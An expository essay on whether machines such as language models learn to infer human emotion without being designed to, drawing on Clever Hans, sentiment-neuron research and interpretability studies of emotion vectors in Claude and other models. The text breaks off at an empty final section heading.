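# Can a machine learn human emotion by observation without being designed to?

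## What would it mean to learn emotion without being designed for it?

Emotion inference means working out what a person feels from evidence such as their face, voice, words or circumstances. Engineers have tried to build machines that do this since the 1990s, but a machine might also learn to do it by accident. A system that learns to predict text or earn good ratings from its users may pick up information about feelings because that information helps with its task. The best-documented early case of such undesigned learning is Clever Hans, a horse whose feats Berlin newspapers covered widely in 1904.

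### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, an elderly former mathematics teacher who spent about four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting machine and a chart of numbers. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof and got a carrot when he was right. He could apparently add, read, name musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date. He also performed for strangers while von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick.

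*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reported tests showing that the horse depended on seeing a questioner who knew the answer. When Pfungst held up number cards that nobody present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst also tested Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 2 of 35 trials (6%) when the questioner was certainly out of sight, and in 89% of 56 trials when the questioner was in view.

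Hans was responding to tiny movements. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

The questioner's feelings affected the horse's answers. Pfungst observed his own state of mind and found that he succeeded with Hans only when he was tense with expectation. His tension rose as the count went on, and its release at the right number made his head jerk involuntarily. When he wanted 10 but concentrated only weakly, Hans overshot to 13 and then 12. When he concentrated harder, Hans stopped at 8, and when he concentrated moderately, Hans stopped at 10. Pfungst later played the horse's role in the laboratory, and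 23 of his 25 human subjects made the same involuntary movements, usually smaller than a millimetre.

Nobody taught Hans any of this. Pfungst thought the horse probably learned to respond to the jerk because it consistently came just before a carrot, while the pins, balls and spoken words varied from lesson to lesson and meant nothing to him. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movements shrank, so the horse practiced on fainter and fainter cues. Pfungst called the result "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education".

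The case shows that a learner can come to respond to the outward signs of human feeling even when its reward has nothing to do with feeling and its teacher neither intends nor notices it. It shows only that such learning is possible, and Hans did not start from nothing. Pfungst thought the horse's eye was far better than a person's at catching movement, an ability that did not come from von Osten. Hans learned to respond to a sign of tension and relief, but there is no evidence that he had any notion of either feeling. Pfungst's deliberate jerks, made without any suspense, worked even better than the involuntary kind.

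### What people feel, what they show and what others see

Describing what a machine has learned therefore requires a few terms. *Affect* is the general term for pleasant or unpleasant feelings, including moods and emotions. *There is no happiness in positive affect*, a paper about how psychologists map these feelings, describes a widely used scheme with two scales, *valence* (from unpleasant to pleasant) and *arousal* (from sleepy to alert). Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, distress is unpleasant with high arousal, and relaxation is pleasant with low arousal.

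An *emotion category* is a named kind of emotion, such as anger or fear. Psychologists disagree about how many there are and whether nature or culture determines them. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (Angkasirisan, 2024) reviews the rival theories, including an evolutionary view, which holds that six emotions are inborn, and a constructivist view, which holds that people construct emotions from valence, arousal and their culture's concepts. One study in the review distinguished 27 categories in people's reports of how they felt about short videos. Engineers who build a system to sort faces into six emotions have therefore taken a side in an unresolved dispute, probably unintentionally.

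*Appraisal* is a person's evaluation of whether an event helps or blocks a goal, whether they expected it, who caused it, and whether they can control it. Many psychologists think emotions arise from these evaluations. In Angkasirisan's example, a traffic jam enrages a driver who is late for an appointment but hardly bothers one with nowhere to be. An observer who sees only the traffic cannot tell which driver is angry.

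*Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, a review of appraisal research, lists five parts of an emotion: the appraisal, the subjective feeling, an urge to act, changes in the body, and expressive behaviour. What a person feels is therefore separate from what they show, and an observer can see only some of the five parts. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that even professional actors use different facial expressions to portray the same emotion.

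The emotion an observer attributes to the person is a third thing. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, describe Sally, who receives a glowing performance review, and her colleague Bob. If Bob wrongly believes that she saw the review in advance, he will not expect her to be surprised, and he will be wrong about her feelings even though his reasoning is sound. Bob may also judge by the standards of his own culture, which may differ from hers.

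These distinctions affect how researchers score machines, because any test of emotion inference needs a *ground truth*, the answer that counts as correct. If onlookers supplied the answers by labelling photographs, a high score shows that the system agrees with onlookers. If the people in the photographs supplied them, a high score shows something closer to knowledge of what those people felt, within the limits of what they can and will report.

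### Four design choices

The tradition of building machines for emotion is called affective computing, a name that comes from the engineer Rosalind Picard. In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Picard imagined a computerised piano teacher that follows the pupil's face as well as the playing. The program offers harder exercises when the pupil is pleased and doing well, and it slows down and encourages the pupil when it detects frustration and many errors. In a book of the same title, Picard (1997) defined the field as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", adding the word "deliberately" to the report's definition. With that word added, it is unclear whether the field includes a program that influences people's feelings by accident.

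"Designed for emotion" bundles together four choices that developers make separately:

- **Labels.** Did anyone mark the training examples with emotions?
- **Objective.** Does the quantity that training improves mention emotion?
- **Components.** Did engineers build in a part for detecting it?
- **Choice of data.** Did anyone select the material because it shows feelings?

Three familiar kinds of system come out differently.

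| System | Labels | Objective | Components | Choice of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial-expression classifier | Emotion names from human observers | Match those names | Often a coding scheme for facial muscles | Faces that display expressions |
| Language model | None | Predict the next piece of text | None for emotion | Text of many kinds, much of it about people |
| Reward-trained assistant | Ratings of whole answers | Produce answers that earn high ratings | None for emotion | Conversations and people's reactions to answers |

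The classifier's labels, objective and components are all designed for emotion. In the usual method, as Ong and colleagues describe it, researchers represent each face in a fixed coding system, measure how human observers sort the faces into preset categories, and train a program to reproduce the sorting. The language model learns to continue text and has no emotion in its labels, objective or components.

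The assistant is the hardest case to classify. Its developers start from a language model and then train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Those judgements can reflect emotion even if nobody mentions it, since a user who feels flattered or soothed may well give a better rating. But if the developer tells its raters to prefer warm replies, emotion enters through the labels by design, and the assistant is no longer learning about warmth without being designed to.

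A system counts here as *not designed for emotion* if it has no emotion labels, no training objective defined in terms of emotion and no component made to detect it. The definition excludes the choice of data because that is a matter of degree. Almost any large collection of human writing or photographs contains expressions of emotion, whatever its purpose. Still, a network that learns about grief from a general scrape of the web is a stronger case of undesigned learning than one trained only on film melodramas.

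A training objective can also reward attention to people in ways its designers did not intend. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of two photographs made image models trained without category labels treat them as similar. On pictures of fish that also had people in them, the models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. One of them, CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions, concentrated on faces, probably because faces help match captions to pictures. This attention to faces is not evidence of emotion, but a sensitivity to expression could develop from it.

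### Recognising, predicting and acting

Competence with emotion comes in at least three forms. Ong and colleagues separate many of the inferences involved by writing each as a conditional probability. *Recognising* an emotion means estimating *P*(*e* | *x*), the probability of emotion *e* given an expression *x*. For example, if someone is smiling, she is probably happy.

*Predicting causes and effects* takes more knowledge, but it doesn't require a visible face. An observer who reasons forward from an event estimates *P*(*e* | *o*, *b*, *d*), the probability of an emotion *e* given the event's outcome *o* and the person's beliefs *b* and desires *d*. An observer can also reason backward from an emotion to its cause, estimating *P*(*o* | *e*), and infer that a man who looks miserable may have lost his wallet. To predict behaviour, the observer estimates *P*(*a* | *e*), the probability of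 an action *a* given the emotion.

Human observers do it with some precision. In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, people judged how a gambler would feel after a spin with known odds. Their judgements depended on the amount won and also on the prediction error:

prediction error = amount won − expected winnings

A gambler who wins 10 dollars should be disappointed if the wheel pays 30 on average and delighted if it pays 2. The observers also thought a shortfall would hurt more than an equal surplus would please. A system that has only learned to associate "won" with "happy" would miss both effects.

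*Using the inference to choose an action* is a further step. The system has to estimate how each possible action would change what the person feels or does next, then pick one that serves its goal. Picard's piano teacher needs all three abilities. It recognises that the pupil is frustrated, predicts that frustration will lead the pupil to quit, and slows the lesson because its goal is to keep the pupil playing. A program designed to sell the pupil a more expensive piano could use the same abilities.

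Hans shows that a learner can acquire one of the three abilities without first acquiring the others. He acted on a sign of human feeling at the right moment, but there is no reason to think he recognised an emotion or could have predicted one. Equally, a program might describe a character's jealousy in fine detail without using jealousy to decide what to do. Evidence for one ability should not count as evidence for another.

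Knowing what someone feels also differs from sharing the feeling. Psychologists often call these cognitive and affective empathy. A swindler may know exactly how frightened a victim is without feeling any of the fear. Picard listed a machine's ability to recognise emotions separately from its ability to "have" them (her quotation marks). Hans needed no sympathy for his questioners either. Pfungst concluded from the horse's behaviour that only the desire for food motivated him.

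### How systems learn, and how researchers look inside

Two training methods matter most for undesigned learning. In *self-supervised learning*, a system predicts hidden or upcoming parts of its own data. Given "She read the letter and burst into", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word, perhaps "tears", becomes more probable. The next word is already in the text, so no human has to label anything. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a reward that depends on the outcome (carrots, in Hans's case), and changes so that behaviour that earns more reward becomes more frequent.

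Behaviour alone leaves it unclear what a system has learned, as it did with the horse that scored 98% on the number cards. One remedy is to vary the situation so that the possible cues no longer occur together, as Pfungst did with his blinders and whispered sums. With artificial networks, researchers can also read the internal activity directly. At each stage of processing, a network turns its input into a long list of numbers. An *internal representation* of something is a pattern in those numbers that carries information about it.

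A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off this activity. They run the network on, say, several thousand short stories whose characters are afraid or calm, record the list of numbers *h* for each, and fit weights *w* and a constant *c* so that the score *w*·*h* + *c* is positive for fear and negative for calm. Then they test the probe on new stories. The network is not trained on the researchers' labels, so probing it does not mean it was designed to learn emotion. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information that separates the two groups and can be extracted with a weighted sum, though the network may not use that information.

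The information may also be something other than what the researchers had in mind. Kauffmann and colleagues took a network that had learned from a large collection of medical images without diagnostic labels, and trained a classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. This classifier, which served as a probe, reached 88.6% accuracy. But the scans came from two collections. The classifier made no errors on the older one, which had no COVID-19 cases, but on the newer and more varied one it raised a false alarm for 40% of the patients without the disease. The network had been treating scans as similar because of text printed on the images. A probe for fear could similarly respond to the word "scream", and researchers can check for this by testing it on stories that imply fear without the usual vocabulary.

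*Steering* tests whether a pattern affects a network's output. While the network runs, researchers either remove the pattern or add it by replacing the activity *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the pattern and *α* sets how strongly they add it. If adding a supposed fear pattern makes the characters in a model's story hide and run from a bear, and removing it makes them walk calmly past, then the pattern influences the output. Researchers have used probes and steering to find and test patterns for emotion inside language models. Pfungst's deliberate head jerks followed similar logic, but he could change only what the horse saw, not what happened in its head.

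Steering also has weaknesses. A large *α* can push a network into states that no real input would produce, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. The pattern may also include other things, such as the style of a horror story, that would make the characters run away too.

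## Why would predicting text teach a system about feelings?

Developers cut a language model's training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and score the model on how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The score is a penalty called the *loss*:

loss = −log *p*(next token | text so far)

With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and about 3.3 bits if it is 1/10. Training lowers the average loss over an enormous amount of text. Reward-based training may also encourage a model to track feelings, but prediction already does so wherever a writer's feelings affect the next token.

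### Angry and content customers

Suppose half the emails a shop gets are from angry customers and half are from content ones, and each email contains the words "I will". Angry customers follow those words with "never" 90% of the time ("never order from you again") and with "happily" 10% of the time ("happily see you in court"). Content customers write "happily" 90% of the time and "never" 10% of the time ("never shop anywhere else").

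A model that doesn't use mood can at best give each word a probability of 0.5, so its average loss on this word is 1 bit. A model that always identifies the mood correctly gives the more likely word a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is 0.47 bits.

Real models have to guess the mood from the earlier text. Say an email opens with "This is the third time I have written", and 80% of customers who write that are angry. The best available prediction weighs both possibilities:

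*p*(never) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the openings of all the emails are this informative, the average loss is 0.83 bits, so even an uncertain guess about mood is better than none. Overconfidence increases the loss, though, because a model that treats every such customer as certainly angry has a loss of 3.3 bits whenever the next word is "happily".

Training favours any internal change that makes "never" more probable after complaints. The writer's mood also helps to predict "refund", "thanks" and exclamation marks, so one internal variable that tracks mood can improve all these predictions. This may be more efficient than learning a separate rule for each.

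The argument fails when mood makes no difference to the text. Knowing that a customer is furious does not help to predict the next digit of an order number. Even where mood matters, the benefit may be too small for a small model to learn to detect it. Saving 0.53 bits on one word of a 200-word email averages less than 0.003 bits per word, and a network with little capacity will improve its predictions more by learning spelling and grammar.

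A surface cue may also be enough to make the prediction. If every angry email contained the word "unacceptable" and no contented one did, a model could link "unacceptable" to "never" and reach the same 0.47 bits as a model that represents anger. The shortcut fails on angry emails without that word, such as "I have now spent three birthdays waiting for this parcel", but training will correct it only if such emails are common enough to matter.

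### Hidden causes of text

Mood in this example is a hidden cause, because it shapes the words but does not appear among them. To test whether a predictor would pick up a hidden cause, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia. Each of its 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author, who believed one set of facts, a different set, or both. The text did not identify the author, yet a probe of the network's activity at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

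The experiment was about beliefs, and the writers in it fell into three distinct groups. Andreas names emotion as another hidden variable behind real text, but real writers seldom fall into such distinct groups by emotion.

A theorem by Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, covers hidden causes in general. They assume that a set of discrete concepts *c* generates both the text so far, *x*, and the next token. Under certain conditions, a trained predictor's internal activity *f*(*x*) is then approximately

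*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** [log *p*(*c* | *x*)] + **b**

where the brackets hold the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts, **A** is a fixed table of weights and **b** is a constant. The activity is thus a set of weighted sums of how probable each combination is, given the text. This would help explain why probes, which also compute weighted sums, often work.

The theorem's conditions include enough data, an expressive enough network and successful training. The text must also nearly determine which concepts produced it. That condition is hard to meet for feelings, since a furious customer may write a polite email. The theorem also assumes that concepts generate text, so it cannot show that anger, as people understand it, is one of those concepts.

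Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case more boldly in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He counted people's thoughts and feelings as part of that reality. His claim depends heavily on the word "well", because a model can improve its predictions a lot by learning grammar and word associations before it has to learn anything about how people feel.

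### The sentiment unit

Early evidence came from a 2017 paper by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text (a byte is roughly one character). The network read each review one byte at a time, kept a running summary in 4,096 numbers called units, and predicted the next byte. Training took about a month on four graphics processors and did not use the star ratings.

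The researchers then trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units, with a penalty that discouraged it from using many of them. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that a single unit tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The best system at the time, which had trained on sentiment labels as well as unlabelled text, reached 94.09%.

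The unit also influenced what the network wrote. When the researchers held it at +1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise. Radford and colleagues suspected the cause was the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

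The researchers wrote that it was an open question why the network learned sentiment so cleanly. They guessed that sentiment is such an important part of a review that knowing it probably helps a great deal in predicting the text.

Reviews are therefore a favourable case. The network had no labels, objective or components for emotion, but the researchers chose reviews as its training data because they wanted good representations of sentiment. They thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review.

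The network also did less well on text unlike its training data. On Yelp reviews, which cover businesses and often discuss hospitality and atmosphere, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, rising by little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. With all the data it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on common words and short phrases. Surface cues are therefore enough to tell whether most of these reviews are favourable.

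Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed that the sentiment unit was less important for classifying sentiment than it had seemed. When they withheld it from the classifier, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and accuracy on a set of short film reviews rose slightly. On the short reviews, classifiers using 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one using the sentiment unit alone, so information about sentiment was spread through the network. They removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, so these results don't rule out that the network used it when writing text.

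They also found a weakness in the usual way of reading the network, which takes the units' values at the end of the text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review cut accuracy from about 92% to 52%, close to chance. The final values depended heavily on the latest words, which is useful for predicting the next byte but not for judging the reviewer's overall opinion. Averaging the units' values over the whole review largely fixed the problem.

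Sentiment in a product review captures only a small part of emotion. It resembles valence and does not separate a disappointed customer from a furious one. Later work found finer distinctions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes representations of many emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Learning from descriptions

Clever Hans could learn only from behaviour. A language model's training text also records a form of behaviour, such as an angry email or a curt reply, but it is full of people saying what they and others feel. They name feelings ("I was mortified"), explain them ("because my boss had read it") and describe what happened as a result ("so I stayed at home on Monday"). Novels even report the feelings that characters conceal.

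Predicting the next word in these passages requires several of the inferences described earlier. To predict the word that follows "She had waited three hours in the rain, and when he finally turned up, smiling, she was", a model has to infer an emotion from an event. To continue "He was too ashamed to", it has to infer an action from an emotion. When the next word is "furious", the writer has in effect supplied an emotion label, although no developer asked for one.

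Learning emotion from text is much easier than working it out from behaviour alone, because people have already worked out an account of feelings and written it down. That makes the claim of undesigned learning less dramatic. The model also learns the account's mistakes, since writers forget, flatter themselves and follow literary convention. If people write that revenge is sweet more often than they find it so, a model that predicts text well will learn the written claim.

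### Does emotion need a body?

Some researchers doubt that words are enough. *Language writ large* argues that language models completely lack *sensorimotor grounding*, which connects people's words to things in the world through their senses and movement. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) asks how anyone without a body could feel the emotions tied to the connotations of many words. On this view, a system that has never had a racing heart is missing part of what "fear" means.

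The objection fails to distinguish having a feeling from knowing about it, and the swindler described earlier needed only the knowledge. Similarly, people blind from birth know fairly well which colours resemble one another, and they learned it from what sighted people say.

*Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language alone could support this sort of knowledge about emotions. The researchers used RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, without images, sound or bodily signals. The model had to classify whether Reddit comments expressed each of 27 emotions. The researchers kept its internal numbers fixed and trained only a short prompt for each emotion, a string of artificial tokens that served as the question. Accuracy was higher for emotions on which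 human raters agreed more. Average accuracy ranged from 68% for realisation to 96% for gratitude, though gratitude's score may partly reflect the presence of the word "thanks".

Li and colleagues then looked for the knowledge behind the answers. Volunteers rated the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: valence, arousal, resemblance to six facial expressions, and six kinds of appraisal. The researchers gave the model each prompt without any comment and searched its 36,864 artificial neurons for patterns that matched these ratings. They found matching neurons for every attribute. A neuron matched valence, for example, if it responded similarly to emotions that people had rated as similarly pleasant.

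Then they set the best-matching neurons for each attribute to zero, between 1,500 and 6,000 at a time. For 12 of the 14 attributes, this hurt accuracy significantly more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. One exception was resemblance to a disgusted face, which the model represented but did not measurably use. The attributes that mattered most in the model also tended to matter more when people judged how similar two emotions were (a correlation of about 0.47).

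This is good evidence that a system without senses can learn distinctions between emotions and use them. It is weaker evidence of learning without design, because the researchers located the neurons using prompts trained on emotion labels. The answers counted as correct were raters' judgments of strangers' comments, so the experiment did not establish what the commenters felt. Li and colleagues studied one model and say their results cannot settle whether emotional feelings are rooted in language.

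Language may still convey some aspects of emotion better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. GPT-3.5, which had trained only on text, matched people's average valence ratings with a correlation of 0.90. Its arousal ratings agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than those people typically agreed with each other. But it did much worse at rating how much people experience a word's meaning through sensations inside the body. On those ratings, GPT-4 came far closer to the level of agreement between people. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but images do not convey sensations such as a racing heart, so part of GPT-3.5's shortfall may have come from its general limitations rather than its lack of a body.

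More recent models have a different gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The models mentioned feelings and other inner states much less often than people do and relied on word associations. Across the 293 words in the first experiment, no model's answers correlated with the human pattern above about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. When the researchers asked for ratings of how strongly words relate to emotion, sensation and other dimensions, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. So the models had much of the knowledge but did not bring it up unprompted as people do. Training after the prediction stage seems to be partly responsible, since models that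 had only learned to predict text were moderately closer to people.

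## What do language models represent about people's emotions?

A model could benefit from tracking feelings but still track them crudely. The network trained on Amazon reviews separated praise from complaint, and RoBERTa had neurons that matched people's ratings of emotions, but neither result shows whether a model can distinguish one person's feelings from another's. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that built the model.

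After Claude had learned to predict text, Anthropic trained it to play a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic may have deliberately shaped Claude's emotional tone in this second stage, called *post-training*. Results from models that have only learned to predict text are therefore better evidence of whether a machine can learn human emotion without being designed to.

### Finding the patterns

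The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour putting up a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, speech and circumstances. In one "nervous" story, a man who has received someone else's parcel keeps wiping his palms on his jeans.

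The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude and recorded its internal activity at each *layer*, or stage of processing. They averaged each story's activity over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The pattern for an emotion *e* was

*v*ₑ = (average activity for stories about *e*) − (average activity for all the stories)

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Some of what remained still had nothing to do with emotion. To find it, the researchers had Claude write dialogues with no emotional content and worked out the main directions *p*₁, *p*₂, … in which activity varied across them. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variation and removed them from each pattern:

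*v*ₑ − Σ (*v*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ

For example, if one of the directions tracked whether a text was about programming, the corrected pattern would no longer respond to that topic. The researchers call the corrected pattern an *emotion vector*. They read an emotion vector by measuring how closely the model's activity at a given token lines up with it. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

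The vectors capture emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction, which may be more stereotyped than emotion in real life. The stories do convey the intended emotions, though. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude write a new set using the same method, then read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly did so.

### Unnamed emotions and changing doses

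The vectors also respond to text other than Claude's own fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages from imaginary users that implied an emotion without naming it. One user had an eviction notice after 18 months without work, one had forgotten a mother's birthday, and one had lost a dog that morning. At the last token before Claude's reply, the vector for the implied emotion was generally among the most active. The "loving" vector was active for all 12, probably because Claude was about to reply kindly, so activity at that point reflects both the user's situation and the coming reply.

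This test has not clearly replicated on another model. Hollowell tried it on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained only to predict text, and his planned analysis identified the right emotion for none of the 12 messages. After he corrected for differences in the vectors' baselines, the right emotion was in the top 15 every time. But he added this correction after seeing the failure, and he treats the result as a clue rather than a finding.

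A stronger test changed only the number in a message from a user who reports taking some amount of Tylenol, a common painkiller. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. A model that only associated "Tylenol" and "pain" with certain moods would not produce this result, because those words were present every time.

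In another version, the user feels great because the pain has gone, and wants more tablets. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user was equally cheerful both times. The vector was responding to the danger, so treating it as a measure of the user's feelings would lead to the wrong conclusion that the user was terrified.

The vectors also locate emotion in a text imprecisely. Hollowell ran his Gemma vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents. They were active across emotional passages, but for 90 of the 171 vectors the strongest response fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear responded most strongly to largely the same passages, so their strongest examples did not separate similar emotions such as "scared" and "unnerved".

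### Valence, arousal and other models

Sofroniew and colleagues next looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differed most. The main direction ran from emotions such as panic to emotions such as joy. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older psychological study, positions along this direction correlated with ratings of valence at 0.81, and positions along the second direction correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups, one group contained anger and hostility, and another contained peaceful contentment.

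Several groups have since looked for the same structure in other models. Hollowell found it in Gemma 2, so a model does not need post-training to acquire it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on two smaller models. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that emotions are arranged in a circle, much as psychologists draw them, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) also reports that they are organised by valence and arousal. The table shows how strongly a single direction correlates with human ratings. The studies used different rating scales and sets of emotions, so small differences between the correlations mean little.

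| Study | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, text prediction only | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B, best result | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B, best result | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Three models, best result | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The finding for valence is robust, but results for arousal depend on the details of the method. Van der Ben and colleagues got the figures in the table with stories written by Gemma, but with stories written by Apertus, neither model exceeded 0.21 for arousal. Hollowell's result for arousal held only with all 171 emotions, and the typical correlation fell to 0.43 when he used random sets of 27. Sun and colleagues reached 0.87 for arousal by combining several directions, so the models probably do contain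 the information, spread across several directions.

Reichman and colleagues (2025) describe a small set of directions for emotion that carried over to eight datasets in five languages. Tak and colleagues (2025) found that emotion inference depended mostly on the middle layers of the models they tested. When they altered the models' internal representations of appraisals, such as who was responsible for an event, the inferred emotions changed broadly as appraisal theory predicts. Inferring emotions this way is closer to reasoning from causes than relying on word similarity would be.

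In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models' outputs instead of their internal activity. They recorded the probabilities that models gave to many emotion words across thousands of situations and used the dependencies between them to build a tree. For instance, optimism would sit below joy if a model gave "optimism" a high probability almost only when it also gave "joy" a high probability. Larger models produced richer trees that more closely resembled those psychologists have proposed. This fits the earlier argument that a small network improves its predictions more by learning spelling and grammar than by learning about emotions.

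### Whose feelings?

A map of emotions is general knowledge about emotions. In conversation, a model also has to keep track of who feels what, since an angry customer should usually not get an angry reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight user messages that should each get a sensible reply with a different emotion from the user's. One user has just lost a job after fifteen years, another complains that Claude's last reply was useless, and a third has put a whole retirement fund into a cryptocurrency. The researchers read the vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before Claude's reply. The two readings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The later reading also predicted the emotional content of Claude's reply better than the earlier one (0.87 compared with 0.59).

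So Claude does not simply carry one mood through a conversation. The figure of 0.11 is low partly because the researchers chose messages where the two emotions should differ, and it does not measure how often Claude gets a user's feelings right.

In a related test, researchers wrote 16 passages that each described two people feeling different emotions in one sentence and referred back to both in the next. Claude connected each emotion to the right person. When one passage mentioned a calm friend again as "her", the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

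To find out how, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and they assigned each speaker an emotion at random. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. Random assignment matters because in ordinary conversation people's moods tend to go together, which would make it hard to tell whose emotion a pattern reflected. The researchers then extracted four sets of vectors:

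- the human's emotion, measured while the human speaks
- the assistant's emotion, measured while the assistant speaks
- the assistant's emotion, measured while the human speaks
- the human's emotion, measured while the assistant speaks

Claude represents the speaker's emotion in one way and the listener's in another, whether the speaker is the human or the assistant. Its representation of the human's emotion during the human's turn resembled its representation of the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The two representations of the human's emotion, one from each turn, did not resemble each other, as they would have if Claude had one representation for the human's feelings and another for the assistant's.

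These "present speaker" and "other speaker" vectors were nearly *orthogonal* (at right angles), so adding one to the network's activity hardly changes the measured strength of the other. A model can therefore represent an angry customer and a calm assistant at the same time. The emotions were arranged similarly within each set, with fear near anxiety and far from joy.

The researchers got very similar vectors when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with two generic people, so neither set was specific to the user or to Claude. Claude apparently uses the same representations for a user, the assistant and characters in a novel. One would expect this if Claude learned them by predicting stories and conversations, in which any number of people take turns speaking.

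The researchers also tested whether the "other speaker" vectors affect what Claude writes. They gave it only the greeting "Hi, Claude" and steered its reply with one vector at a time. With the "present speaker" vector for fear, Claude wrote as a frightened person begging for help, while with the "other speaker" vector for fear, it wrote "You're safe". The "other speaker" vector for anger produced an apology, and the one for nervousness produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help."

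This is the most direct evidence in the study that a representation of another person's feelings can change how a model treats that person. The greeting expressed no anger or fear, so the difference came from the vector. But the evidence is limited, because the paper gives only one reply per emotion and some of the replies make no sense. For example, steering towards a surprised listener made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

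It is also unclear whether the "other speaker" vectors represent the other speaker's emotion or the appropriate reaction to it. The anger vector resembled the "present speaker" vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". The fear vector resembled those for "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "paranoid" and "trapped". A vector that means "the other person is angry" and one that means "apologise now" would both lead to an apology. Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors represent some of both.

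### No lasting record found

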